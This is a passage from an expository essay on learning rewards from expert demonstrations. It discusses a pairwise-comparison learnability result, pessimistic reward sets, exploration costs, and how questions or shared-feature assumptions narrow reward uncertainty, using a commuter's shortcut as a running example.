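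Yet the problem is easy, because a learner that always picks A is wrong on at most one prompt. That prompt will probably appear in the training data unless it is rare, in which case the mistake matters little. Hanneke and colleagues give a general method for such cases. It first learns to pick the good response from a pair in which the other is bad. It then compares every pair of candidates and returns the one with the most wins. If all the comparisons between good and bad responses are correct, a good response beats every bad one and a bad response can beat only other bad ones, so the winner is good.

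They prove that some learner succeeds exactly when the alignment dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of response pairs for which every way of making one response good and the other bad in each pair matches some possible reward function. It is 1 in the example with A and B, because only one prompt is exceptional.

The failure comes partly from scoring each response separately. The lowest score for A comes from one reward function and the lowest score for B from another, but no single function gives both responses their lowest scores. PIRLO's comparison loses information at the bridge in the same way. If the learner judged each complete strategy against one reward function at a time, flipping a coin between A and B would have a worst-case average reward of 0.5, which is better than the worst case for either response alone. This is still far below what the learner can achieve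 by picking A, because the worst case doesn't account for the exceptional prompt being only one among many.

Hanneke and colleagues show that a learner can have enough information for a good decision even when no option is good under every remaining reward. This does not show that pessimistic reward sets are wrong, because the setting and the goal differ. They study single decisions with labelled examples of good and bad responses, which a learner with one expert's recordings does not have. Their result also tolerates occasional errors on rare prompts, while the inner set is meant to exclude every reward that is not feasible.

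### What narrows the sets

Trips by other drivers reduce the uncertainty about $q$, but someone has to take them. If the expert explored the shortcut with $x = 0.5$, each trip would lose 0.1, so the 738 trips that narrow the band to 0.1 would lose about 74 in total, the value of 74 punctual arrivals. According to Jiang and Xie, systems that make one decision at a time often include a small amount of random choice so that their logs can be used to evaluate other policies. If a driver took the shortcut at random on 1% of trips, collecting the 738 trips would take about 74,000 commutes.

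When there are several decisions in a row, how a learner uses this exploration matters as much as how much of it there is. Suppose drivers explore independently at ten junctions, with probability 1% at each. Only one trip in 10,000 contains a particular pair of detours. A method that evaluates whole sequences by reweighting recorded trips needs trips that contain such combinations, and its data requirement can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. A method that estimates the dynamics state by state can use different trips to estimate the effect of each detour, then combine the results.

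But when the main road closes, more trips down the shortcut by other people would not help, however many there were, because the missing information is about the driver's preferences. Asking the driver one question can supply it. If the driver says that they would rather take the shortcut than stay at home, $x$ must be at least $-0.4$. The shortcut is then worth between 0 and 1, and staying at home is not better under any of the four rules.

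*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati and colleagues) lists human feedback and demonstrations from other environments and other experts among the ways to reduce the ambiguity, but notes that this information is not always available. A learner that can ask only a few questions should choose ones that bear on the decision it faces. For example, asking whether the driver prefers the shortcut with $q$ at 0.45 to the main road would narrow the range of $x$ near 0.6, but would not help the learner choose between the shortcut and staying at home.

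When nobody is available to answer questions, the learner can use assumptions about the structure of the reward to connect choices that the driver made in different places. Suppose the archive contains a second junction, where the driver takes a scenic road that is on time 90% of the time instead of a plain road that is always on time. If the shortcut is attractive only for its view, and the view is worth the same $x$ on both roads, then $x + 0.9 \geq 1$, so $x$ is at least 0.1. The shortcut must then be worth at least 0.5, so the closed main road is no longer a problem. Brown and colleagues describe rewards by shared features so that preferences shown in one state apply to others. The same assumption can mislead the learner. If the driver takes the scenic road to stop at a bakery, the lower limit of 0.1 has no basis, and more recordings of the same two choices would not reveal the mistake.
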